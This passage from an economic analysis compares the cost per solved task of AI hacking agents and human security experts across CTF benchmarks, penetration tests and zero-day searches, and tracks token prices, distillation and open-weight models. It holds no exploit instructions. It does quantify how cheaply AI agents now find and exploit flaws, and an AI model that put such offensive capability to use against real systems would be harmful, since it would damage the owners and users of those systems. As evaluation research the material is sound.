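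AISI's full set of CTF challenges has 95 tasks at four difficulty levels, and outside security companies helped build the advanced ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at the hardest level. If it solved the reverse-engineering task at that rate and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost $2.42, and the human would still cost about 250 times as much.

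It may well have been more reliable than that. In AISI's tests of how long a task models can complete with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks estimated to take over eight hours. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

The 12 hours are less certain than the $1.73. AISI has few timings for tasks of this length, so the figure may depend on one person's speed. Another expert might have taken six hours or 20. Even at six hours and $50 an hour, the human would cost 173 times as much as the agent.

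The larger problem is that this was one task, and evaluators tend to publicise striking examples. AISI cautions that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly, but easily completes others that humans find hard. On a task the agent never solves, the human is cheaper whatever they charge, so a cost ratio from one task can't represent the whole suite.

A study by the research firm Lyptus allows a rough estimate of the cost gap on tasks that models find harder. It involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With budgets of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take an expert about three hours, which would cost $180 at $60 an hour. AISI's attempts, with a budget 25 times as large, cost about $10 on average, so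 $10 is probably a high estimate for an attempt in the Lyptus study. At that price, a success would cost about $20, and the expert would cost nine times as much. The real ratio could easily be several times higher, but this estimate gives no reason to expect a ratio of 347 on a typical task near the limit of a model's ability.

Human experts can also cost many times more than models in security work other than solving challenges. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compared models with experts at drawing attack graphs, which map the routes an attacker could take through a system. The experts took 30 to 90 minutes per exercise. At an assumed $45 an hour, they cost $22.50 to $67.50, which was 62 to 450 times as much as the models. The experts' graphs were the standard for judging the models', so the lower price did not guarantee equally good work.

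### Ten professionals on a university network

In 2025, Lin and colleagues tested agents and people on a university computer science department's network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals a flat $2,000 each and asked them to work at least ten hours. They also built ARTEMIS, a harness in which a supervising model directs other agents to investigate several leads at once. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only its first ten hours counted towards the score, which combined the difficulty and seriousness of the flaws found.

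The study's summary reports that ARTEMIS finished second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and that "certain ARTEMIS variants" cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Those results come from different versions of ARTEMIS. The $18 version used GPT-5 throughout and finished seventh, ahead of five of the professionals. The version that finished second used a mixture of models and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the average tester's salary.

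Dividing the cost of ten hours by the number of valid findings gives a figure closer to cost per solve. The table assumes that each version of ARTEMIS spent money at a steady rate and that each professional worked exactly ten hours.

| Tester | Score | Valid findings | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 95.2 | 9 | $590 | $66 |
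| Average professional, at salary | 61.2 | 6.9 | $601 | $87 |
| Average professional, at the study's flat fee | 61.2 | 6.9 | $2,000 | $290 |
| Best professional, at salary | 111.4 | 13 | $601 | $46 |

At salary rates, the average professional cost about three times as much per finding as the cheaper version of ARTEMIS and 1.3 times as much as the better one. The best professional scored higher than the better version and cost less per finding. These gaps are close to the estimates from 2024 and far below AISI's, although they are more than three times wider when calculated with the flat fee instead of salary rates.

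The findings varied in value. Eight of the professionals found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS missed unless the researchers gave it hints. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers could not load its page. Replacing professional testers with ARTEMIS would therefore change which flaws a company finds as well as how much it pays.

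The bill also leaves out people's work. Someone had to check the cheaper version's 11 reports, five of which were invalid. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and a university IT staff member monitored the network. Adding one supervisor at $60 an hour would raise the cheaper version's cost from $18 to $78 an hour, more than the professional's. The researchers had computer science students do this work, and students would presumably cost less.

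### Which gaps survive correction

Some corrections would raise the human cost and so make agents look better. Typical employees are probably slower than contest winners, and a calculation that omits q understates how often they fail.

Reusing knowledge lowers the human cost per flaw. A tester may need 30 minutes for the first of five similar flaws and ten for each of the others, an average of 14 minutes. At $50 an hour, that cuts the human cost for known flaws from $25 to $11.67, only a third more than the agent's $8.80. Agents can also save work if their operators let them keep notes or scripts, but evaluations normally start each attempt without any.

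Wages vary much more between countries than model prices do. If a professional's wage is a quarter as high, the ratio of human cost to AI cost is also a quarter as large.

Paying someone to supervise an agent raises the total cost by the largest proportion when the agent is very cheap. CTF challenges run on isolated machines, so nobody needs to watch the agent, but an operator working on a real system might want someone to supervise it. At $50 an hour, watching GPT-5.5 for 11 minutes would cost about $9, or about five times the model's $1.73 cost.

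The table applies these corrections to the ratio for known flaws from April 2024 and to AISI's reverse-engineering task. The supervision time for the older agent is an assumed ten minutes per attempt, the time limit in the website tests. The last row also uses a lower wage for the supervisor.

| Assumptions | Known flaws, 2024 | AISI's task, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human at $50 an hour, no supervision | 2.8 | 347 |
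| Human needs half the time | 1.4 | 173 |
| Human earns a quarter as much | 0.7 | 87 |
| Someone watches every attempt | 0.8 | 55 |
| All three changes | 0.2 | 19 |

Lower wages or full supervision would each make the human cheaper than the 2024 agent, so a ratio of about three is weak evidence that the agent costs less. The agent in AISI's example remains 19 times cheaper after all three changes, so when the ratio is several hundred, the human baseline can contain quite large errors without changing which is cheaper, at least for the task described.

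With full supervision, the model's fee would also be only 16% of the cost of solving AISI's task. Halving the price of tokens would then cut the total by 8%, whereas it would halve the cost of using an unsupervised agent.

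## Cheaper tokens, fewer tokens and higher success

Halving token prices halves the cost per solve of an unsupervised agent only if the agent uses as many tokens as before and succeeds as often. The calculation has three factors:

cost per solve = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

This is the cost-of-pass formula, C/R, with the cost of an attempt split into the price per token and the number of tokens. Suppose an agent uses 2 million tokens per attempt, at an average of $5 per million, and succeeds half the time. An attempt costs $10 and a solve costs $20. A newer model is 20% cheaper per token, needs half as many tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. An attempt now costs $4 and a solve costs $5, a quarter of the original cost.

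| Change | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | $10 | 50% | $20.00 |
| Price down 20%, nothing else | $8 | 50% | $16.00 |
| Tokens halved, nothing else | $5 | 50% | $10.00 |
| Success up to 80%, nothing else | $10 | 80% | $12.50 |
| All three | $4 | 80% | $5.00 |

The price cut contributes least, although it is the only one of these changes that a buyer could read off a price list.

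Raising the success rate can save only so much, because the rate can't exceed 100%. An agent that already succeeds half the time can at most halve its cost per solve this way, while one that succeeds 5% of the time could cut it to a twentieth. If an agent never succeeds, its cost per solve is undefined, and lower token prices don't change that.

The three factors also affect each other. Longer reasoning uses more tokens but often raises the success rate. Tripling the tokens lowers the cost per solve only if the success rate more than triples, which is impossible on a task the agent already solves more than a third of the time. The price per token also depends on how the agent works, because it is an average over new, cached and written tokens. In the earlier hypothetical 50-step attempt, the average price was $2.07 per million tokens without caching and 27 cents with it, at the same list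 prices.

### Cheap tokens without cheap solves

The 2024 study of zero-day flaws by Zhu and colleagues includes an example of misleading token prices. The researchers ran their team of agents on GPT-4 and two open-weight models.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Average cost of a run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $10 read, $30 written | $4.39 | $24.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.00 | $0.30 | No successes |
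| Qwen 2.5 72B | $0.90 | $1.41 | No successes |

Qwen's tokens cost less than a third as much as Llama's, but its runs cost almost five times as much. At those prices, Qwen would have used about 1.6 million tokens per run and Llama about 100,000. Neither model exploited any flaws. Both often repeated the same wrong approach, and Llama's refusal rate was 31%. GPT-4 had the most expensive tokens, but it was the only model that exploited any flaws, so only its cost per success was finite.

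The cost of a solve can also fall while tokens get more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

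### The price of a capability and the price of the newest model

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate compares the lowest cost, at different dates, of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Because the score is fixed, the fall reflects cheaper tokens and fewer of them, but not any gain in success.

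In January 2025, for example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in cost.

Prices fall fastest just after models first reach a score, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If hacking follows the same pattern, most of the cost of a newly possible attack would disappear within months. But none of the five benchmarks covers security, and the rate varies by subject, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics.

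Better hardware explains only a small part of this. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. That alone would cut costs by about a third each year, while a 13-fold fall is a cut of 92%. Epoch AI also credits small models that match older large ones, more efficient software for running models, and shorter reasoning. For instance, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

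Prices for the newest and strongest models have followed a different pattern. The table compares list prices at three dates and shows what the hypothetical 50-step attempt would cost at each, without caching.

| Model | Date of price | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Cost of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 | $10 | $30 | $30.25 |
| o1 | Early 2025 | $15 | $60 | $45.75 |
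| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | $8 | $40 | $24.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | Late 2026 | $2 | $10 | $6.15 |

Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, would cost only 19% less than GPT-4 did in 2024 for the same tokens. It can do far more with them, so it is much better value, but someone who always uses the best model shouldn't expect to pay much less per token.

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes the same pattern at three companies. Prices keep falling for small and mid-range models, while prices for the most capable ones hold steady or fall more slowly. A single OpenAI announcement widened the price gap between its cheapest and most expensive models from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices also fell at different rates below the top tier, halving every 1.10 years for economy models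 and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. It reports a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026.

### Why estimates of the fall disagree

Other estimates are much lower than Roodman's. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and calculated the trend over 2025 and 2026 in three ways. The price of a given model, tracked from month to month, fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about 52% a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than companies cut the price per token.

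A fall of 52% a year is about a twofold drop, compared with Epoch AI's thirteenfold. The gap is probably partly due to what each study tracks. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so their figure suits a buyer who switches as soon as a cheaper model appears. *The Price of Intelligence* tracks posted prices across a whole market, including models that a careful buyer would have abandoned. Its quality-adjusted figure is also based on the price of tokens, so it leaves out any savings from shorter answers.

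Benchmarks also introduce error, because a model that saw the answers in training looks like better value than it is. When Zhu removed the tests suspected of this, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the annual rate changed by two-thirds. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that token prices for a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. It has since called that data less than ideal, because it did not account for reasoning models and was unusually prone to contamination.

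A projection of hacking agents' costs based on these trends therefore needs a wide range. An attack that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year at Epoch AI's average rate and $48 at the rate in *The Price of Intelligence*.

### Halving every few months

Erol and colleagues measured the trend directly in cost per correct answer. They tracked the frontier cost-of-pass, the cost of the cheapest available option, as companies released new models between May 2024 and February 2025. To each test they fitted the curve

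V = ae⁻ᵇᵗ + c

where t is the number of months since the first release, b sets the speed of the fall and c is a floor that the cost approaches. The part of the cost above the floor halves every ln(2)/b months. That took 2.6 months on MATH-500 and 7.1 months on the AIME, the two tests of competition mathematics. On the easier and more knowledge-based tests, the cost typically dropped sharply with the first few models and then levelled off.

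*The Price of Progress* (2025) restates these rates as 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year. Those figures extrapolate nine months of data to a full year and ignore the floor. Only the part of the cost above the floor halves, so a cost that starts at $12 with a floor of $2 falls to $7 after one halving time and $4.50 after two, and never goes below $2.

Most of the fall in cost on the AIME probably came from higher success. The frontier started at the human's fee of $20 a problem, and each time a new model could solve another problem, a few cents or dollars of tokens replaced that fee.

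Using more tokens with the existing models helped much less. Erol and colleagues tried majority voting, where a model answers three or four times and the most common answer wins. Voting tripled or quadrupled the tokens used and did not lower the frontier cost on any of the six tests. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its answer lowered the cost by 25% on GPQA-Diamond and 7% on BBQ, the test of social bias, but had no effect on the other four.

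The most successful technique, TALE-EP, prompts the model to estimate how many tokens a problem needs and then stay within that estimate. It cut the frontier cost by 67% on school word problems, 50% on GPQA-Diamond and 17% on the AIME, but by only 0.2% on MATH-500. Voting would be an especially poor use of money on a CTF challenge, because the automatic check already identifies the right answer.

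### The forecast in the zero-day study

Zhu and colleagues predicted that an agent at the level of GPT-4o would become 3 to 6 times cheaper within one to two years, making it "substantially cheaper than a human expert". They based this on list prices. GPT-4o's price had halved in six months, and Claude 3.5 Haiku cost a third as much as GPT-4o per input token. The forecast appears in a revision of the 2024 paper that cites work from 2025, so the two years may not be over yet.

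A fall of that size would cut the study's cost per exploit from $24.40 to between $4.07 and $8.13. List prices alone have fallen by about that much. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a fifth as much as the study's GPT-4 per input token and a third as much per output token. With the same number of tokens and the same 18% success rate, an exploit would cost between $4.88 and $8.13.

That calculation is conservative, because Sol is much stronger than GPT-4o and should succeed more often. A model that only matched GPT-4o would also be cheaper than Sol. At Epoch AI's average rate, a fixed capability gets 13 times cheaper in one year and 169 times cheaper in two, which would make the forecast far too low. At the quality-adjusted rate in *The Price of Intelligence*, it gets 2.1 and 4.3 times cheaper, close to what the researchers expected. A direct test would run newer models on the same 14 flaws at current prices,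 but none of the studies discussed here has done that.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at equal prices

Evidence from security work in 2026 suggests that agents are using fewer tokens and succeeding more often. Irregular, working with OpenAI, ran GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 226 FrontierCyber challenges, which use current software and hardware with no planted flaws. If both models are assumed to have the same price per token, Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's. That saving must come from using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them.

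Astra also solved 86 of the challenges, and Sol solved 34. Sol failed 5.6 challenges for each one it solved, compared with 1.6 for Astra, so Astra's cost per solve included far fewer failures. The table shows how much the higher success rates would lower the cost per solve if an average attempt cost the same with either model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall in cost per solve from success alone |
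|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 78% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 56% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | None |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks in many stages) | 27% | 59% | 54% |
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | 15% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% | 2% |

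On the short network tasks, Sol already succeeded so often that a perfect score cuts the cost per solve by only 6%. Any larger saving there has to come from fewer or cheaper tokens. On FrontierCyber as a whole, Astra's higher success rate alone cuts the cost per solve by 60%. Astra's tokens could therefore cost up to 2.5 times as much as Sol's before a solve became more expensive, even if Astra used as many tokens per attempt.

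Irregular gives no dollar figures. It compares costs only for successful runs, so the comparison depends partly on which challenges each model solved. Astra's largest gain was in the Easy tier, where successful runs may be short, and this could have lowered its average cost.

### One browser flaw, three searches

The steepest fall in cost was for finding a single flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that a 25-hour search with the best model available at first cost $350 and did not find the flaw. In July 2026, finding it cost $43. In September, one of seven models on general sale found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. According to Xint, the flaw was not in the models' training data.

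The cost of finding the flaw fell tenfold in about two months. The pace of change before July is less clear, because Xint dates the failed search to May in one place and to eight months before the latest result in another.

The failed search cost $14 an hour and the September search about $20 an hour, so a lower hourly cost can't explain the improvement. The newer model finished in less than a hundredth of the time the older one ran before it stopped. This is consistent with the newer model needing far fewer tokens, though hourly spending also depends on how fast a model runs and how many copies work at once.

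Xint sells automated security testing, so it benefits from a story about rapidly falling attack costs. The comparison also covers only one bug, and the $4.24 leaves out failed attempts and money spent on the other six models. If the September model found the flaw one time in four and failures cost the same, each success would cost about $17. That is still well below $43, but the July figure might need a similar correction. An attacker searching other code would also have to pay for searches that had no critical flaw to find.

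### What could push the cost back up

Longer reasoning could cancel out the savings from cheaper tokens, as *The Price of Intelligence* found for completed tasks in general. The business school IMD (2026) gives an example: if the price of a unit of AI work falls by 90% but a job needs 50 times as many units, a $1 job becomes a $5 job. For a hacking agent, the cost per solved challenge would then fall only if the success rate rose more than fivefold.

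*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on AI trends, points out that reasoning models do better the more their users spend on them, while the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly. An evaluator testing the limits of the newest model may therefore face rising costs even as last year's results become cheap to repeat.

A buyer can often avoid the extra expense by staying with the older model. But the cheapest option can disappear if a company withdraws an older model or ends a promotional price. An operator who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't face that risk.

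Prices might also be too low to last. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the apparent progress is a subsidy. If companies were charging half of what their service costs and began charging the full amount, prices would double. Progress would offset that in a little over three months at a 13-fold annual fall, or in about 11 months at the slower rate in *The Price of Intelligence*. A subsidy distorts the long-run trend only if the share of costs it covers changes.

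Flat-rate subscriptions make the cost per solve harder to see. The competitor at BSidesSF paid $100 a month, or about $23 a week, for a limited weekly allowance of tokens. If a subscriber used a week's allowance to solve 50 challenges, each would cost 46 cents. If the same tokens cost $200 at list price, an operator paying by the token would spend $4 per solve. The provider could double the subscriber's cost per solve by halving the allowance, without changing any advertised price. Subscribers also have less reason to stop a hopeless attempt, because it costs them nothing extra until the allowance runs out.

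Human work will not get cheaper at the same rate as tokens. Another reader of the Epoch AI article argued that the cost of finished work includes retries, checking and human approval, and so should fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score. With full supervision, the model's fee was about 16% of the total cost of AISI's reverse-engineering task, so a 13-fold fall in that fee would lower the total by only 15%.

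Finally, the targets may get harder. Evaluators replace tests that agents have mastered, so the cost per solve they publish can rise even while the cost of every individual challenge falls. Attackers could see a similar rise if defenders use cheap agents to fix the easy flaws first, leaving only those that are expensive to exploit. According to Irregular, Astra was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully. If an agent can't break into such a system at all, cheaper tokens reduce the cost of its failed attempts but don't produce a solve.

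## Small and open-weight reasoning models

In early 2025, small reasoning models began to match much larger models on CTF challenges. By mid-2026, open-weight models could do many of the same tasks as closed models released a few months earlier, usually for much less money. The savings are largest on tasks that both kinds of model solve easily and disappear on tasks that only the most capable models can solve.

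### Why small models have cheap tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers set during training. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with a tenth as many parameters needs about a tenth as much computation per token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. The computation per token then depends on the number of parameters in that part, called the active parameters.

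The Chinese company DeepSeek has two open-weight models, V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4 Flash, with 284 billion, 13 billion of them active (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Pro therefore needs almost four times as much computing per token. Pro's tokens cost about three times as much as Flash's in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, but at launch its list price for new input was 12 times Flash's, so computing needs are only a rough guide to what a company will charge.

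Small closed models can be just as cheap. *SecProbe* (2026), a system that generates security tests, lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Flash costs $0.22 and $0.66 outside peak hours.

Token use still affects cost. In DeepRed, Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that MiMo-V2 Flash used 58.1 million tokens per run and Grok Code Fast 1 used 8.8 million, although most models took a similar number of steps. MiMo's runs would be cheaper than Grok's only if its tokens cost less than a sixth as much.

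### How distillation works

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. For a reasoning model, the developer gives the teacher problems with answers that a program can check, records its full reasoning, and discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer. The student then learns to predict the remaining transcripts, which include how the teacher broke up each problem and recovered from mistakes as well as the final answer. The developer pays for the teacher's tokens once, and each later attempt costs only what it takes to run the student.

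DeepSeek documented its distillation process in January 2025, when it released six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters trained on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, its much larger reasoning model. But a small, capable model isn't necessarily distilled. OpenAI, for example, has not said whether it trained o3-mini on a larger model's outputs.

In other cases, distillation is only alleged. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active.

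### o3-mini leads in early 2025

Princeton University runs a leaderboard for the 40 Cybench challenges that Zhang and colleagues collected. In early 2025, o3-mini led it with a solve rate of 25%, ahead of o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model whose tokens cost far more. The last column of the table below divides each model's total cost by its number of solves.

| Model | Solved, out of 40 | Total cost | Cost per solve |
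|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 10 | $5.88 | $0.59 |
| o1-preview | 8 | $117.89 | $14.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | $12.90 | $1.61 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 7 | $265.89 | $37.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 | $16.95 | $2.42 |
| o1-mini | 5 | $10.44 | $2.09 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | $7.97 | $1.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | $0.48 | $0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | $2.93 | none |

The leaderboard doesn't define its cost column, but the figures are almost certainly the total token cost of one run through all 40 challenges, including failed ones. If they were costs per challenge, testing GPT-4.5 would have cost more than $10,000.

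According to a note on the leaderboard, the researchers didn't yet know o3-mini's price, so they used o1's price of $15 per million input tokens. At that price, o3-mini's reported bill of $5.88 would buy at most 9,800 tokens per challenge, about an eighth of what GPT-4o's bill would buy. That is implausibly few for an agent that keeps rereading its transcript. OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens for o3-mini, which would allow up to 134,000 tokens per challenge, so the note is probably out of date. If the note did still apply, o3-mini's real bill would have been about 43 cents.

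o3-mini's lead in solves is less certain than its advantage in cost. It ran once, and the 95% interval for 10 solves out of 40 goes from about 13% to 41%, so its two extra solves could be luck. Luck is a poor explanation for a cost per solve 25 times lower than o1-preview's.

GPT-4o mini cost even less per solve, but it solved only three challenges. Switching to o3-mini added seven solves, at about 77 cents for each additional one.

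### Cyber-Zero and its simulated terminal

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used distillation to train small models for CTF challenges. The researchers needed transcripts of agents at work, but organisers often shut down a contest's servers when it ends, so agents can't attempt many of the old challenges. Players' writeups, which explain their solutions, usually survive. The researchers collected 6,188 writeups from 543 contests, excluding the contests that supplied their test challenges.

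Two copies of DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, then acted out each challenge. One played the contestant and saw only what a real contestant would see. The other played the Linux terminal and made up a plausible output for each command instead of running it. The terminal copy had the writeup and the flag, and could add a short hint when the contestant was stuck.

The researchers generated three transcripts per writeup and kept only those that reached the correct flag and passed several checks. They trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 9,464 of these transcripts.

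The mistakes in the transcripts were useful. When Zhuo and colleagues generated each transcript in a single pass instead, the solutions were more direct and had few errors. Training on these single-pass transcripts lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's solve rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of challenges for high-school students, from 41.8% to 25.3%, and the model repeated the same command three times in a row in 73.5% of its attempts. Training on the two-copy transcripts raised its solve rate to 64.8%, and it repeated commands this way in only 11.1% of attempts.

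In the main test, each model attempted each of 323 challenges once, with a limit of 40 rounds. The published costs cover only attempts that captured a flag. The last column estimates the cost per solve, assuming failed attempts cost as much as successful ones.

| Model | Solved, out of 323 | Cost of the solved challenges | Average per solved challenge | Estimate including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
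| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | $44.44 | 32 cents | 73 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 120 | $22.16 | 18 cents | 50 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 108 | $3.09 | 2.9 cents | 8.6 cents |
| DeepSeek-V3 (the teacher) | 98 | $2.81 | 2.9 cents | 9.5 cents |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 71 | $0.23 | 0.3 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 108 | $0.59 | 0.5 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 75 | $0.12 | 0.2 cents | 0.7 cents |

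*Cyber-Zero* describes the $44.44 as an average, but it must be a total. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's price of $3 per million input tokens, $44.44 would buy almost 15 million tokens. That is about 370,000 for each of the 40 rounds, which exceeds the model's context window of 200,000.

Training on a teacher model's transcripts raised Qwen3-32B's solve rate from 22.0% to 33.4% and barely changed its estimated cost per solve. The trained model also solved more challenges than its teacher. This is possible because the teacher had hints when it produced the transcripts, and Qwen3-32B learned only from the successful ones.

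On these estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 45 times as much per solve as the trained Qwen3-32B. But 75 of the Qwen model's 108 solves came from the high-school challenges. It solved only 26 of the 192 university-level challenges and seven of the 40 from Cybench.

The costs are also based on the lowest price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies sell access to the same models. A company that trains its own version of Qwen3 may not find a host willing to run it at the ordinary price.

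### The same tasks at two prices

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with closed models of similar ability. AISI calculated the cost per task using only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. It also calculated the cost of using 100 million tokens to attack a cyber range that would take a human about 20 hours.

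| Open-weight model | Closed model | Cost per shared task, open and closed | Cost of a range run, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper per task than Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. AISI gave each model five attempts per task and doesn't state whether the costs cover one attempt or all five. This affects the dollar amounts but not the ratios, provided AISI counted attempts the same way for both models in each comparison.

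Like any comparison limited to shared solves, this one leaves out failures and the harder tasks, where the cheaper model is more likely to waste money. The open-weight costs are also estimates based on the developers' prices, because AISI ran the models through other providers.

AISI found that the open-weight models performed like the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

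The open-weight models did worse on the range. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and V4 Pro fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5. V4 Pro's $1.19 is therefore the cost of an attack it did not finish. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has only a few ranges.

### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro looks both cheap and expensive

Kassianik and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about V4 Pro. On Cybench, it had the highest cost per solve of any model in their main comparison, at about $1.29 per successful attempt. The smaller V4 Flash cost $0.34 with a similar cap.

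Failed attempts explain much of the difference from AISI's result. V4 Pro's 114 attempts cost $64.58, and 50 of them succeeded. If the other 64 all hit the $0.75 cap, they cost $48, leaving about 33 cents for each success. That is close to AISI's 28 cents, but the tasks and prices were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The price of V4 Pro also depends on the provider. Kassianik and colleagues tested it on May 15, when DeepSeek was selling it at a 75% discount, but they calculated its cost from the average price of three providers. TokenMonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers*, a June price comparison, lists 15 providers. The median provider charged about 3.7 times as much as DeepSeek for the same tokens.

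The table applies DeepSeek's prices to the earlier hypothetical 50-step attempt, with caching. Prices are per million tokens.

| V4 Pro price | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price at launch, April 2026 | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 | $0.32 |
| Discounted price, until August | $0.435 | $0.0036 | $0.87 | $0.08 |
| New price, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $0.18 |
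| New price, peak | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $0.37 |

Without caching, the same attempt would cost $1.31 even at the discounted price, more than 16 times as much. AISI's figure of $1.19 for 100 million tokens is possible only if at least 98% of them came from the cache. In Kassianik and colleagues' study, the share of requests that missed the cache varied from run to run.

High costs and a low spending cap may also have reduced V4 Pro's solve rate. Its attempts averaged 21 tool calls at about 2.7 cents each, while Flash averaged 96 calls under its $0.80 cap. At the launch price and without caching, the hypothetical attempt would reach $0.75 after 16 steps. With caching, it could continue for more than 100. V4 Pro may also have written a lot of reasoning between commands, which would also use up the budget in fewer calls.

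In a third comparison, in May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it judged similar in both ability and price. On tasks that both solved, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. CAISI used the launch list price, but the discount DeepSeek was offering that month cut all three token prices to a quarter of their launch level. At the discounted prices, V4 Pro would have been at least 65% cheaper on every benchmark.

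That advantage shrank in August, when DeepSeek raised its prices. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports a rise from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens during peak hours, which matches the output price for Flash. V4 Pro's peak price rose about threefold for new input and twelvefold for cached input. AISI's 28 cents would therefore become about 85 cents to $3.40 at peak times, depending on the mix of tokens. Even the higher figure is well below the $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

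Because the model is open-weight, buyers can use another provider, but the one with the lowest advertised price may not be the cheapest for an agent. DeepInfra (2026) offers a slower service at $1.04 for input and $2.08 for output, both below DeepSeek's peak prices. But OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists a service with those prices that charges 8 cents for cached input, nearly twice DeepSeek's rate. The hypothetical attempt would cost 39 cents there, slightly more than at DeepSeek's peak price.

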